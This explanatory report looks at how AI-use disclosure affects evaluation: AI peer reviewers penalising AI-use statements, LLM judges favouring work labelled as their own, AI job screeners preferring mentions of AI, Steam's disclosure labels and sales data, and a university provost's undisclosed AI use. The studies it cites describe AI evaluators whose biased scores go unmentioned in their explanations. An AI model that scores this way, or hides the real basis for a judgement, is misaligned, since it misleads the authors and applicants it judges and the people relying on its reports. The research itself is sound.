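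In all eight settings that tested it, the penalty was also larger when the statement named ChatGPT than when it referred to "generative AI tools". Journals such as those of the JAMA Network require the tool's name, so this could affect real authors. But none of the six reviewers came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so they may have been marking down a competitor. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models can favour work labelled as their own. Ten models scored lists of story ideas out of 7, and gave about 0.4 points more when the label said "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, whoever had made the list.

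There was only one wording per level, so a reviewer may have reacted to the phrasing instead of the AI's role. The AI author statement, for instance, is the only statement of AI use in which the authors don't take responsibility for the content, and that omission might deserve a penalty of its own. The agent statement is also blunter than most real ones, which tend to say that AI "assisted" with experiments. The papers all came from one machine learning conference, and the models ran at low reasoning effort, often without any reasoning before they answered. More reasoning could make a model fairer, or more attentive to the statement. (By their own account, the researchers had Claude write the code, help design the experiments and draft the paper, which they would probably have to file somewhere near "agent".)

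### How a small drop becomes a rejection

To test whether a drop of 0.19 points out of 10 could affect acceptance, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the best 27.4% are accepted, as at ICLR 2026. This gave 41 accepted papers, all with the "no AI" statement. They then switched one of these papers at a time to the agent statement and rejected it if its new rating fell below that of the best rejected paper.

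The reviewers aren't fully consistent, so some papers would fail a second review even with the same statement. The researchers used each paper's other "no AI" review to measure this inconsistency, then subtracted it. The table shows the result for every setting in which the agent statement significantly lowered the ratings.

| Reviewer and setting | Average drop in rating | Extra share of accepted papers rejected |
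|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, rating alone | 0.19 | 18 percentage points |
| Argon, rating alone | 0.48 | 16 |
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 |
| Sonnet, after a review | 0.13 | 10 |
| Argon, after a review | 0.32 | 8 |
| Jev, expected rating | 0.44 | 77 |

(The 10 points for Sonnet did not pass the correction for multiple tests.)

The average drop in rating is a poor guide to the number of rejections. Ratings move in steps of two, so an average drop of 0.19 means that roughly one rating in ten fell by a full step and the rest did not change. Most papers would be unaffected, but a few would be rejected. When asked for a rating alone, Sonnet gave the same paper two different ratings in only 6% of cases, so few of the papers it accepted would have been rejected on a second review anyway.

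Jev's two rows come from the same reviews. As an invented example, suppose Jev gives a paper a 30% chance of deserving a 10, a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 10% chance of deserving a 6. The most likely rating is 8, and the expected rating, which is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, is 8.4. If the agent statement changes the probabilities to 20%, 60% and 20%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the expected rating falls to 8.0.

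This paper keeps its place under the most likely rating but probably loses it under the expected rating, because the expected rating took 111 different values in the experiment and many accepted papers were just above the cut-off. The agent statement lowered the expected rating for 144 of the 150 papers. Review forms don't allow such fine scores, but a conference that sorted papers by a model's probabilities would get them automatically.

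These effects would be smaller at a real conference. ICLR 2026 collected about four reviews per paper. If one came from Argon, its penalty of 0.48 would lower a paper's average by 0.12, and an area chair could still overrule the result. The simulation also assumed that only one paper disclosed agent work, but 24 of the 160 sampled papers did. If every paper disclosed it and lost the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change.

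The results for lighter AI use do not rule out a penalty of up to 0.21 points for some reviewers. That is slightly more than the drop that led Sonnet to reject an extra 18% of its accepted papers.

In the earlier example, an author who stayed silent lost an average of 1 point out of 100. If a single AI reviewer made the decision, an author with an otherwise acceptable paper would lose between 8 and 18 points by plainly disclosing agent work. The author could probably avoid this loss without hiding the AI use by writing that AI "helped" with the experiments, which isn't clearly false.

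### Other labels, other models

Cheong and colleagues showed their news article to two small language models as well as to people, and collected 2,520 AI ratings. The note about AI assistance lowered ratings on a 7-point scale by 0.11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B, similar to the drop among human readers. Unlike the human ratings, the models' ratings also varied with the author's race or gender. Without the note, GPT-4o-mini rated the article 0.14 points higher when the author was Black than when the author was Asian, and Qwen rated it 0.13 points higher for women than for men. With the note, these differences largely disappeared.

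Cheong and colleagues suspect that training against prejudice had made the models overcorrect, and that this correction no longer held once AI use was mentioned. The article was always the same, so disclosure arguably made the ratings fairer, but it also lowered a Black author's rating more than an Asian author's. These differences are harder to interpret because some biographies mentioned expertise in health care for particular communities, which may have seemed relevant to a health article. Both models are also much less capable than today's.

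Authorship labels can sway models much more than people when the work is literary. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) had 13 models choose which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, better matched a given style. The models picked GPT-4's passage 30% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% when they were swapped, a gap of 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for human readers.

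*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) partly fills the gap left by the missing OpenAI model. Popov gave identical documents different filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude", and asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Argon to mark the writing out of 10. On 90 AI-written texts, all three gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI model's name than under a person's. On four texts that Popov had written, Sonnet gave higher marks under the AI labels and the other two didn't. So OpenAI's model does respond to labels, though these labels named a text's writer rather than describing how it was written, as an AI-use statement does.

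The label's effect can even reverse depending on how the document reaches the model. When Popov pasted in one short text, the Claude label raised the average mark Sonnet gave from 3.56 to 4.25, but when Sonnet opened the same text as an uploaded file, the label lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. A conference would have to test its own set-up, since results from a different set-up may not carry over.

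Reading an AI evaluator's reviews wouldn't be enough to tell whether it penalizes authors for disclosing AI use. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the other to a language model, and 62% of the time when the labels were reversed. According to Leysen and colleagues, the models' explanations in that study didn't mention the label. An author marked down for an AI-use statement might therefore get a review that criticizes only the experiments.

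### AI screening of job applications

There seems to be no comparable experiment on an applicant's AI-use statement. The nearest is *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote only the self-introduction in 566 real CVs. One version mentioned practical use of AI for tasks such as drafting, and another didn't mention AI. All seven AI screeners chose the first version more often, by a margin of wins over losses that ranged from 9% to 81% of comparisons. They also chose it more often than a version that stressed checking AI's output and keeping decisions with people.

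Reif and colleagues found the opposite with human evaluators, who thought AI users were lazier and less competent. Some of the AI evaluators' preference may be reasonable, because many jobs now call for AI skills, but it also appeared in applications for jobs such as chef. Applicants who say they use AI at work are claiming a skill, but a screener wouldn't necessarily welcome the disclosure that AI helped with the application, because that help makes a cover letter weaker evidence of the applicant's skills.

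An applicant's choice of AI tool can help or hurt them even if they disclose nothing. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. In the worst combination of models, about 8% of well-qualified candidates fell behind weaker ones only because a different model had written their letter. Small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst. This unfairness would remain even if employers hid applicants' answers about AI use from the screening software.

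### Whether to hide the statement

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but consider not showing it to AI reviewers. They compare the statement to authors' names, which many conferences hide so that reviewers judge only the work. They argue that nobody would mark down a paper because a master's student collected the data instead of a professor.

Leysen and colleagues report that their AI reviewers lowered the rating of otherwise identical papers without checking code or data. They give this as their reply to the objection that experiments planned and run by an AI agent deserve extra scrutiny, since the lower rating did not result from any scrutiny.

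That reply is good but incomplete. Suppose serious hidden errors occur in 10% of papers whose experiments were run by people and 20% of those whose experiments were run by agents. A reviewer who can't check either kind would be right to trust a paper with agent-run experiments a little less, even if the two papers match word for word. But nobody has shown that the error rates differ like this. The penalties also don't look like careful estimates of risk, because they depended on which model did the reviewing, whether it wrote a review first and whether the statement said "ChatGPT". And they fall only on candid authors, while describing the same experiments as "AI-assisted" would probably avoid them.

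It seems better to use two AI reviewers, one that rates the paper without seeing the disclosure statement and another that uses the statement to decide which scripts and results to check, then reports specific errors. An AI agent's mistakes would still count against the paper, but the disclosure alone wouldn't.

Another option is to tell reviewers how to treat the disclosure statement. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that reviewers get no such guidance, and that better forms for authors won't help while reviewers still penalise honesty. Mao and colleagues reduced their screeners' preference by instructing them to separate attitudes to AI from merit. With an AI reviewer, though, deleting a section is simpler than relying on an instruction to disregard it.

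Deleting the section works only for AI reviewers that the conference runs itself. At ICLR 2027 the statement is part of the paper, so a reviewer who uploads the PDF to a chatbot uploads the statement too. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model, which might reveal some of these uploads. Keeping the statement on the submission form until the first ratings are in would prevent them, and would also protect authors from human reviewers' prejudice.

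## App and game stores: the rules and the market evidence

A store has to show AI-use statements to customers if they are meant to help them decide what to buy, whereas a conference could keep such statements on record but hide them from its reviewers. Unlike journals, stores also have a public record of how thousands of products with and without a statement fared. The best such record comes from Steam, Valve's large store for PC games.

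### How Steam's rule works

Valve introduced its disclosure rule when it relaxed its policy on games with AI content. In 2023 it had been wary of these games for legal reasons, but on 10 January 2024 it announced that it would release "the vast majority" of them if developers promised that the games contained nothing illegal or infringing (Kerr, 2024, *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam*). So the rule began at least partly as a way for Valve to see what legal risks it was taking on.

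According to Valve's *Content Survey*, the documentation for developers, and Video Games Chronicle's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content*, the 2024 process worked like this:

1. Before submitting a game for review, the developer filled in a survey. Its third part, after general and mature content, was about generative AI.
2. The developer described any pre-generated content, which AI had helped make during development, such as a painted background.
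3. The developer separately described any live-generated content, which AI makes while someone is playing, such as a character's improvised replies. This required an account of the guardrails against illegal output. (Valve doesn't accept live-generated sexual content in adults-only games at all.)
4. Valve's reviewers compared the answers with the game and its store page.
5. Valve published much of the description on the store page, and players could report games that they thought broke the rules.

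The 2024 definition of pre-generated content included code. Read literally, it required a programmer who had accepted a few lines from a coding assistant to disclose the AI use under the same heading as a studio that had generated every picture in its game.

Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. Valve now says the section is about content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", and that efficiency gains from AI tools are "not the focus". Artwork, sound, narrative, translation, the store page and marketing materials all count, according to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*. Developers answer yes or no to whether the game uses generative AI for any of these, as GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* reports. They no longer have to disclose coding assistants, according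 to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*.

PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that Valve has kept the two categories from 2024. But Valve now also warns that it will remove a game from the store if the developer doesn't build guardrails for live-generated content.

This threshold suits a store, though a sensible threshold for a journal would be nearly the reverse. The form's wording still leaves some cases unclear, such as whether it counts if an artist paints over an AI sketch, so that the game ships with the sketch's composition but not the sketch itself.

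Valve said on 3 November 2026 that its reviewers check before release whether a game's AI use is properly disclosed, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). In the same announcement, it said reviews were taking up to 12 business days. Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, attributes the backlog to a flood of new games, many of them made with AI.

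A reviewer can catch a developer who falsely answered "no" about AI use if the game's art has obvious errors, such as characters with six fingers. A competent AI painting looks like any other painting, though, and a reviewer with a long queue is unlikely to ask for the layered files. Valve's documentation also sets no particular penalty for failing to disclose pre-generated content. Video Games Chronicle calls the disclosures voluntary in practice.

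### Sweeney's objection

The best-known critic of the rule is Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a competing store. In November 2025 Sweeney argued that an AI tag "makes no sense for game stores" because almost every future game will involve AI. Sweeney wrote that the tag does make sense for art exhibits, where authorship matters, and for marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to know about rights. *On Steam AI disclosures* (2025), a blog post by a hobby developer, quotes the remarks.

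By June 2026, Sweeney was calling Steam's AI disclosure requirement "really irresponsible of Valve" and comparing the label to a scarlet letter that makes it much harder for a developer to succeed (Koselke 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*).

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If nearly every game will carry the label, customers can't use it to avoid AI, and it can't put one developer at much of a disadvantage against another. If the label ruins a developer's chances, customers must find it informative. The label could do real harm now and become meaningless later, but then the harm would fade without Valve doing anything. The January 2026 rewrite also weakened the first argument. AI may well be involved in nearly all production, but a studio whose programmers use it every day can still ship a game with no AI art, voices or text.

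Supporters of the label reply that customers are entitled to choose. The composer Joris de Man says that players have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell calls the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance", according to The Dispute Index. If some people won't buy a game once they know AI made its art, the lost sales result from the choice the label is meant to allow. Employers and reviewers are in a different position because they owe applicants and authors a fair judgement, while customers have no duty to buy a game.

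That reply holds as long as the label gives customers the information they want. But the same label covers a game with one AI-generated poster and a game made entirely of AI-generated content. A customer who objects only to the second kind may skip both, and the developer of the first then loses a sale because of a misunderstanding.

Industry workers seem to share this concern. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 GamesIndustry.biz survey in which 88.4% of industry workers supported disclosure, but close to half disagreed with limiting it to content that players consume. Those who disagreed also complained that the disclosures are vague. Typically, a developer says it made some content with AI and then reviewed it, but doesn't specify which content, how much of it or what the review changed.

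### Apple, Google Play and itch.io

Apple and Google, which run the main phone app stores, don't appear to have a question like Valve's. Their guidelines cover what an app does, regardless of how it was made.

Since November 2025, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* have required apps to tell users clearly if they share personal data with outside AI services, and to get permission first. The guidelines also forbid hidden features, so a developer may not get a photo editor approved and then switch on an image generator that reviewers never saw. In October 2026 Apple tightened its rules against AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, as Moon (2026) reports in *Apple updates App Store rules*.

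Google Play's policy on AI-generated content covers apps that produce it, such as chatbots and image generators. Developers must keep these apps from generating prohibited material and let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

Both companies therefore regulate roughly what Valve calls live-generated content, but not pre-generated content. An AI agent could write an entire banking app, and the developer wouldn't have to tell either store. Not requiring disclosure is easier to defend for a banking app than for a game, because a customer who wants to pay a bill cares whether the app is safe and works, and reviewers can test some of that directly. But the phone stores also sell games, and a game with AI art that needs a label on Steam apparently needs none on an iPhone, even if the customer and the art are the same.

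The store itch.io, which is popular with small developers, is stricter in some ways. People also use it to sell packs of artwork, sound and code for building games. Since November 2024, sellers of these packs have had to say whether the packs contain AI-generated material and whether that material is graphics, sound, text or code. Customers can filter by the answer, for example to see only work whose sellers say they used no AI.

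Sellers of game assets on itch.io have to answer a question about AI use even if the answer is no, much as authors do at Elsevier. Sweeney accepts that labels make sense in this kind of marketplace. A developer who buys a pack of textures and uses them in a game on Steam has to answer Valve's question about them, and can only answer truthfully if the seller did.

### From a fiftieth of new games to half

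Anyone can count Steam's labels, and several people have. In July 2025 Totally Human Media found 7,818 games with a disclosure, or 7% of everything on Steam, according to Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI*. (Video Games Chronicle reports that nearly 8,000 such games came out in the first half of 2025 alone. That must be a misreading, because it would be a large majority of all the games released in those months.)

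For *Three years of AI on Steam*, the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz checked all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a later community count of 63,600 releases. The table also includes a figure for 2025 from Burton's *AI in Games* (2025), an analysis for the market data company Game Oracle.

| Games released in | Share with an AI disclosure | Source |
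|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.7% | CriticalPixel |
| February 2024 | about 7% | fragwyz |
| 2025, up to November | about 21% | Burton |
| mid-2026 | about one in three | fragwyz |
| October 2026 | 49.9% | CriticalPixel |

In mid-2026 fragwyz extrapolated the trend and expected the share to cross 50% in 2027 or 2028. It practically got there in October.

Most of the growth in Steam's output has also come from labelled games. In fragwyz's count, monthly releases without a label rose from about 1,030 to 1,320, while labelled releases rose from about 13 to 530. Some of the labelled games would surely have been made anyway, with art from another source.

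Part of the increase came from older games. Using archived store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the labelled games with significant revenue had added the label after release, in one case 20 months later. These additions clustered around the January 2026 rewrite. Although the rewrite narrowed the rule, it apparently prompted many developers to comply, perhaps by reminding them of the rule.

The disclosure rate on Steam is now several times that of the medical journals, but the compliance rate is unknown. Surveys of how many developers use AI don't help much, since they include the coding and office work that Valve exempts. Chen notes that games with over 1,000 reviews are less likely to carry an AI label. Successful studios may keep AI out of what players see, or they may be more careful about what they admit.

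### The Game Oracle estimate

The most widely reported evidence that AI hurts sales comes from Burton's analysis. According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, it covers 9,879 paid games released on Steam between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use. Burton excluded obvious spam.

Only developers know their sales, so Burton counted the reviews each game received in its first month, a common stand-in across the industry. fragwyz assumes about 30 copies sold per review. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* gives the raw comparison:

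| | With AI disclosure | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in the first month | 4 | 7 |
| Games with no reviews | 19.8% | 15.2% |
| Positive ratings, games with at least 100 reviews | 84.6% | 88.3% |

Notebookcheck calls the figures of 4 reviews for games with a disclosure and 7 for games without one averages, but they are probably medians, because a few hits with thousands of reviews each would make the mean much higher. At 30 copies per review, the typical game with a disclosure sold about 120 copies in its first month and the typical game without one sold about 210.

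Review counts are a reasonable stand-in for sales if buyers of games with and without an AI disclosure are equally likely to write a review, but they may not be. If buyers who discover AI art in a game write angry reviews more often, review counts would make games with a disclosure appear to sell better than they do. Burton also couldn't separate reviews by people who bought the game on Steam from reviews by people who got it elsewhere.

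A bigger problem is that developers who use AI may differ from those who don't. Burton dealt with this using a causal diagram, in which each arrow stands for an assumption that one thing affects another. The important arrows start from factors that affect both AI use and reviews, such as having a publisher.

An invented example shows why these matter. Suppose 100 games have a publisher and get 50 reviews each, while 900 have no publisher and get 5 each. AI use has no effect on the number of reviews, but 10% of the first group use it and 30% of the second. The games with AI would then average 6.6 reviews and the others 10.6, which is 38% fewer for the games with AI, because they are less likely to have a publisher. The gap disappears when games with publishers and games without are compared separately.

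Games with a disclosure had 52.6% fewer reviews after Burton adjusted for publisher, the developer's experience, the type of game and the release date. That is larger than the raw gap of 43% (4 reviews against 7). If AI were used mainly by beginners without publishers, the adjustment should have narrowed the gap. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the raw gap describes typical games and the adjusted one comes from a statistical model, but inexperience and the lack of a publisher don't seem to explain the result.

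Something Burton couldn't measure, most obviously quality, might explain the result. A studio that can't afford an artist may use AI for its pictures, and it probably can't afford testers or advertising either. PC Gamer quotes Game Oracle's response that, to explain the result, a hidden factor would have to nearly triple the odds of using AI and also reduce reviews by 22%.

The 22% figure can't be right as quoted, because a factor that reduces reviews by 22% can't create a gap of more than 22%, even if every game with AI had it and no other game did. The number presumably measures something else. A realistic hidden factor could still account for much of the gap. If 60% of games with AI and 30% of the others had a tiny budget, and this reduced reviews by 70%, that alone would leave the games with AI with 27% fewer reviews. The remaining effect of AI would then be a drop of about 35% instead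 of 53%.

The other difficulty is that the developers of some games in the comparison group used AI without disclosing it. Burton assumed that developers disclose, because defying the store that controls their income would be riskier than telling the truth. But Burton's own estimate that disclosure loses a developer 53% of sales undermines this assumption. If the worst sanction is losing all sales, a developer who cares only about money will disclose only if the chance of being caught is above 53%, and Valve's reviewers are unlikely to catch that large a share of undisclosed AI use.

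Developers who use AI without disclosing it could bias the estimate in either direction. If AI content reduces a game's sales even without a label, their games lower the comparison group's sales, and the true effect of AI is larger than 53%. But the developers who hide it successfully are probably the ones whose AI art looks good. In that case, games with poor AI art are overrepresented among those that disclose, and the estimate exaggerates AI's effect on an average game.

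Game Oracle found hardly any drop in sales among weak games and a severe one among those with the most potential. Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* quotes its estimate of a 40% to 60% drop for "good" studios. The label may be deterring buyers, which would have little effect on games that nobody finds. But the pattern could also reflect troubled projects, since an experienced studio may turn to AI for one game because that game is short of money or time.

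Tech4Gamers goes further and concludes that the largest studios suffer most. But the typical game in the sample has fewer than ten reviews, so the sample is weak evidence about the largest studios. There are also prominent exceptions. PCGamesN mentions the huge success of *Arc Raiders*, whose developers generated some of its voice lines with text-to-speech tools.

fragwyz got a similar result by a simpler method. Among games released in the same month, those with a label were only about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews. This isn't independent confirmation, because the two analyses share many games and use the same stand-in for sales, and fragwyz didn't adjust for publisher or experience. What it adds is the trend. The ratio had not improved in two years, although the label went from rare to common in that time. If the penalty came from the label marking a game as unusual,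 it should have shrunk.

fragwyz also compared the statements of 138 games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 that had fewer than 50.

| Disclosure statement | Successful games | Unsuccessful games |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 22 words | 13 words |
| Mentions AI art | 57% | 72% |
| Mentions AI voices | 24% | 8% |
| Uses minimising words such as "assist" | 59% | 41% |
| Reassures players that people checked the output | 21% | 12% |

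Studios that can pay for marketing can also pay someone to word the disclosure statement carefully, so we can't conclude that nine more words increase a game's sales.

### What players write in their reviews

A game's review count suggests how many people bought it, and the reviews show what those people thought of it. The largest study, *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), collected 508,192 English-language reviews. It compared games that disclose generative AI with games that players had tagged as using procedural generation, an older technique in which the game's own rules build its levels or worlds. Players recommended the AI games in 68.4% of reviews and the procedural ones in 86.3%.

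The gap is striking, but it is weak evidence about the label. The comparison group is games with procedural generation, which players rarely regard as a way to save money on artists and which some players seek out. The list of AI games was also incomplete. It had 5,970 titles, though Totally Human Media had already counted 7,818 in July 2025.

Most of the gap comes from free games. Among paid games, 78.9% of reviews for AI games were positive recommendations, compared with 86.9% for procedural games, a difference of 8 points. Among free games, the shares were 50.1% and 83.1%. The gap among free games is uncertain, though, because the paper's breakdown by genre shows AI games slightly ahead in the free-to-play category. The 8-point gap among paid games is closer to the gap of about 4 points that Game Oracle found in ratings.

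Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mention AI. Of those, 49.5% recommend the game, compared with 68.4% of all reviews of AI games. Leaving them out would raise the overall rate to only about 69.3%, so open complaints about AI account for about one point of the 18-point gap. The rest could come from players who dislike AI but don't mention it, or from games that aren't very good.

Bazzaz and Cooper then analysed 600 of the reviews that mention AI. They deliberately oversampled negative reviews, so the sample shows the kinds of complaint but not how common each is. Many reviewers took uncorrected errors in AI art, such as extra fingers, as a sign that the developer didn't care. Some objected on principle, including one who called a game almost perfect but couldn't recommend it because of some AI set dressing. Others enjoyed games built around AI, such as one whose characters can hold a conversation.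 A few complained that a developer should have used AI to fix a bad translation.

Several players had also checked the disclosure against the game. One developer disclosed AI only for audio, but a player saw it elsewhere too. Another described AI as a source of "creative references", which a player disputed, citing the number of fingers on the hands. A third claimed to have always been open about AI, but a player checked old copies of the store page and found otherwise.

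From such cases Bazzaz and Cooper conclude that developers who disclose only part of their AI use get no credit for disclosing it, and that players treat them as if someone else had exposed them. They connect this to Schilke and Reimann's finding that exposure by others reduces trust more than disclosure does. The conclusion is plausible, but it is an interpretation of a set of reviews, not something they measured. Measuring it would require comparing the ratings of games that used AI in similar ways but disclosed all, part or none of it. Players who believed a partial statement had no reason to write about it, so they don't appear among the complaints.

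The cases show that players enforce Steam's rule in a way that journal readers mostly don't. Thousands of people may look closely at a game's art, and any of them can post an accusation on the page where the game is sold. This makes AI use more likely to be discovered, but only when it leaves visible mistakes.

Two smaller studies found less of a difference. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, counted words linked to criticism of AI in negative reviews. The rate was 22.3% for games with the label and 17.2% for games without it. The true difference could be anywhere from −3 to +13 percentage points, mainly because only 19 games without a label had enough negative reviews to include. The word list also contains "lazy" and "soulless", which players used to criticise games long before any were made with generative AI.

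Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, report that players reviewed games that disclosed AI use about as well as the rest of Steam's catalogue, with a median of 85.9% positive reviews in a subsample. This calls for some caution because Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers, but the figure is close to Game Oracle's 84.6%.

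Games with an AI disclosure had only slightly lower ratings than other games, but far fewer people bought and reviewed them. A label on the sales page would produce this pattern, because people who object to AI would read it and leave without buying, but unattractive screenshots would have much the same effect.

### Separating the label from the content

Game Oracle compared games that have both AI content and a label with games that mostly have neither, so its comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content. Measuring the label's effect would require comparing an AI game with a label to the same game without one, and measuring the content's effect would require comparing that unlabelled game to a version made by people.

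Suppose a game would sell 100 copies if people had made all of it and 47 if it had AI content and a label, as Burton's estimate implies. If the unlabelled AI version would sell 80, the label reduces sales by 41% and accounts for most of the loss. If it would sell 50, the label reduces sales by 6%, and most of the loss comes from the game itself. Burton set out to estimate the total effect of using AI, so the 53% loss fits both cases, and the data don't justify the phrase "AI stigma".

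The laboratory experiments varied only the label and mostly found much smaller drops, such as 6% in ratings of creative writing. They don't rule out a large effect on sales, though, because someone choosing among the 1,850 games released in a month needs only a slight reason to skip one.

Valve could measure the label's effect directly because it has the sales figures, which everyone else has to guess from reviews. It could show the disclosure near the top of the page to a random half of visitors and further down to the other half, so that nobody loses access to the information. The game would be identical, so any difference in sales would come from the label's prominence. If 2% of visitors normally buy, about 160,000 visits would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one tenth, to 1.8%.

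Outsiders could estimate the effect of AI labels by studying games whose developers added them late. When a label appears on a game that has been on sale for a year, the content usually hasn't changed, so a fall in new reviews compared with similar games would suggest that the label had an effect. The wave of late labels around January 2026 is especially useful because a change in policy probably prompted many of them. Labels added after players have found AI art are less useful, since the scandal could reduce sales by itself. This method also can't measure a label's effect in the first month after release, when most sales happen.

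Another comparison is with games that disclosed AI only for code under the 2024 rule. People made the art, voices and writing in these games, so players could hardly have disliked how the AI content looked. If these games also sold far worse than similar games without a label, the label would be the more likely cause, though AI-written code can make a game worse too.

Comparing stores would also help, because the Epic Games Store had no comparable label in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index. If the label deters customers, games with AI should make a larger share of their sales on Epic than similar games without AI do. If the games themselves are the problem, they should sell equally badly in both stores. Sweeney has Epic's sales figures, which are half of the data needed for this test.

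## Cases in research and publishing

The best-documented case of undisclosed AI use in academic publishing is that of Santiago Schnell, who resigned as provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College in the United States on 28 October 2026.

### The Dartmouth provost

On 9 August *The Washington Post* published a guest column by Schnell about AI cheating at universities. The newspaper requires guest writers to confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the news outlet Semafor ran a month of guest columns from three American newspapers through the detector Pangram. Pangram labelled ten of the 310 columns as AI-written, including Schnell's, which scored 100%.

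Schnell replied that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. He added that the newspaper had edited the piece several times and that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

The first part of that answer made the accuracy of the detector almost irrelevant. Someone who has a chatbot refine the arguments of a column can't truthfully confirm that AI was not used to manipulate it. (The rule is so strict that, read literally, it also excludes anyone who used a spellchecker, but Schnell had gone well beyond that.)

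The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, then tested more of his work. Its article *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reports a median Pangram score of 96% for his publications from that year. Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026) reports that there were nine, including two mathematical papers. His writing from before ChatGPT was classified as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). That comparison is a good reply to the objection that detectors mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text, because his first language was the same in both periods.

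Schnell told the students by email that he used AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization", among other things. The students also ran the email through a detector, which labelled it AI-written. Schnell then said that he had drafted the email himself and used an AI tool on the language.

On 25 September Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, appointed a committee of four Dartmouth professors and one trustee. It had less than a month to determine how Schnell had used AI, whether he had met the publications' rules, whether he had been honest about it and whether he had violated Dartmouth's own policies. The committee relied on his emails and the logs of his Dartmouth account with Claude. Its report, Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), explains that the committee did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to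 reach its findings.

Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth in July 2025. The committee reviewed only those he wrote as sole or lead author, and concentrated on cases where the publication had a rule on AI, records indicated AI use and the disclosure was missing or incomplete. It found violations in two pieces. Because the committee looked for the clearest cases, readers can infer little about the other pieces from that number.

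One of the two was the newspaper column. The other was a paper on chemical kinetics that he published as sole author in *ChemSystemsChem* on 16 September, after the first accusation but before the committee existed. Peer reviewers had asked for major revisions. According to the logs, Schnell gave Claude the manuscript files and the code with the request "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo". He also had it revise a figure, asked it to write a report on the paper as if it were a referee, and asked whether it saw any scientific reason not to submit the paper. He had ChatGPT write a version of the response to the reviewers and had Claude check it. The committee concluded that he had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, find errors in code and generate figures. The journal required authors to disclose such use, but he had not disclosed any.

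His explanations made matters worse. On 22 September he wrote to Beilock that he had relied on author instructions from before 2025, which had since changed. He said the new ones required disclosure only if AI had developed the paper, translated it or made substantive edits, and added, "This wasn't the case, but a disclosure would have been the best approach." The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On 6 October he disclosed to the journal that ChatGPT had helped with the language, code review and consistency checks, but he didn't mention Claude, whose logs the committee had.

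The committee also reports that Schnell handed over his work laptop but not the logs of the personal AI accounts he had used for his writing. It says he did not meet the committee when asked or propose another time. It concluded that he had changed his writing in significant ways with AI, and that he "was not forthcoming" about it. It also found that he had breached at least one publication's requirement and a newspaper's policy, and had fallen short of three Dartmouth standards, including the honour principle.

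These were not disciplinary findings. The committee didn't follow the procedures for complaints under those policies, and it recommended no sanction. Schnell resigned the day after the report, less than two weeks before faculty leaders were due to hold a no-confidence vote. In Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock writes that resigning was Schnell's own decision and that senior leaders should meet the highest standards. Schnell referred the Associated Press to his lawyers, who didn't immediately respond.

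The missing statement in the chemistry paper was a breach, but at that stage an innocent explanation was still possible. The case became one of misrepresentation when he emailed Beilock and denied substantive AI edits that the logs record. The disclosure to the journal was also misleading, because it would have led an editor to think that ChatGPT was the only tool involved. If he gave the newspaper the confirmation it requires of guest writers, that was another false statement.

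The committee didn't call any of this fraud, and "not forthcoming" is milder than "lied". To establish fraud, it would have had to show that he knew his statements were false. He knew what he had typed into Claude a short time earlier, but people disagree about which edits are substantive, and he may have sincerely believed his own were not. A meeting with the committee would have been the obvious place to explain that.

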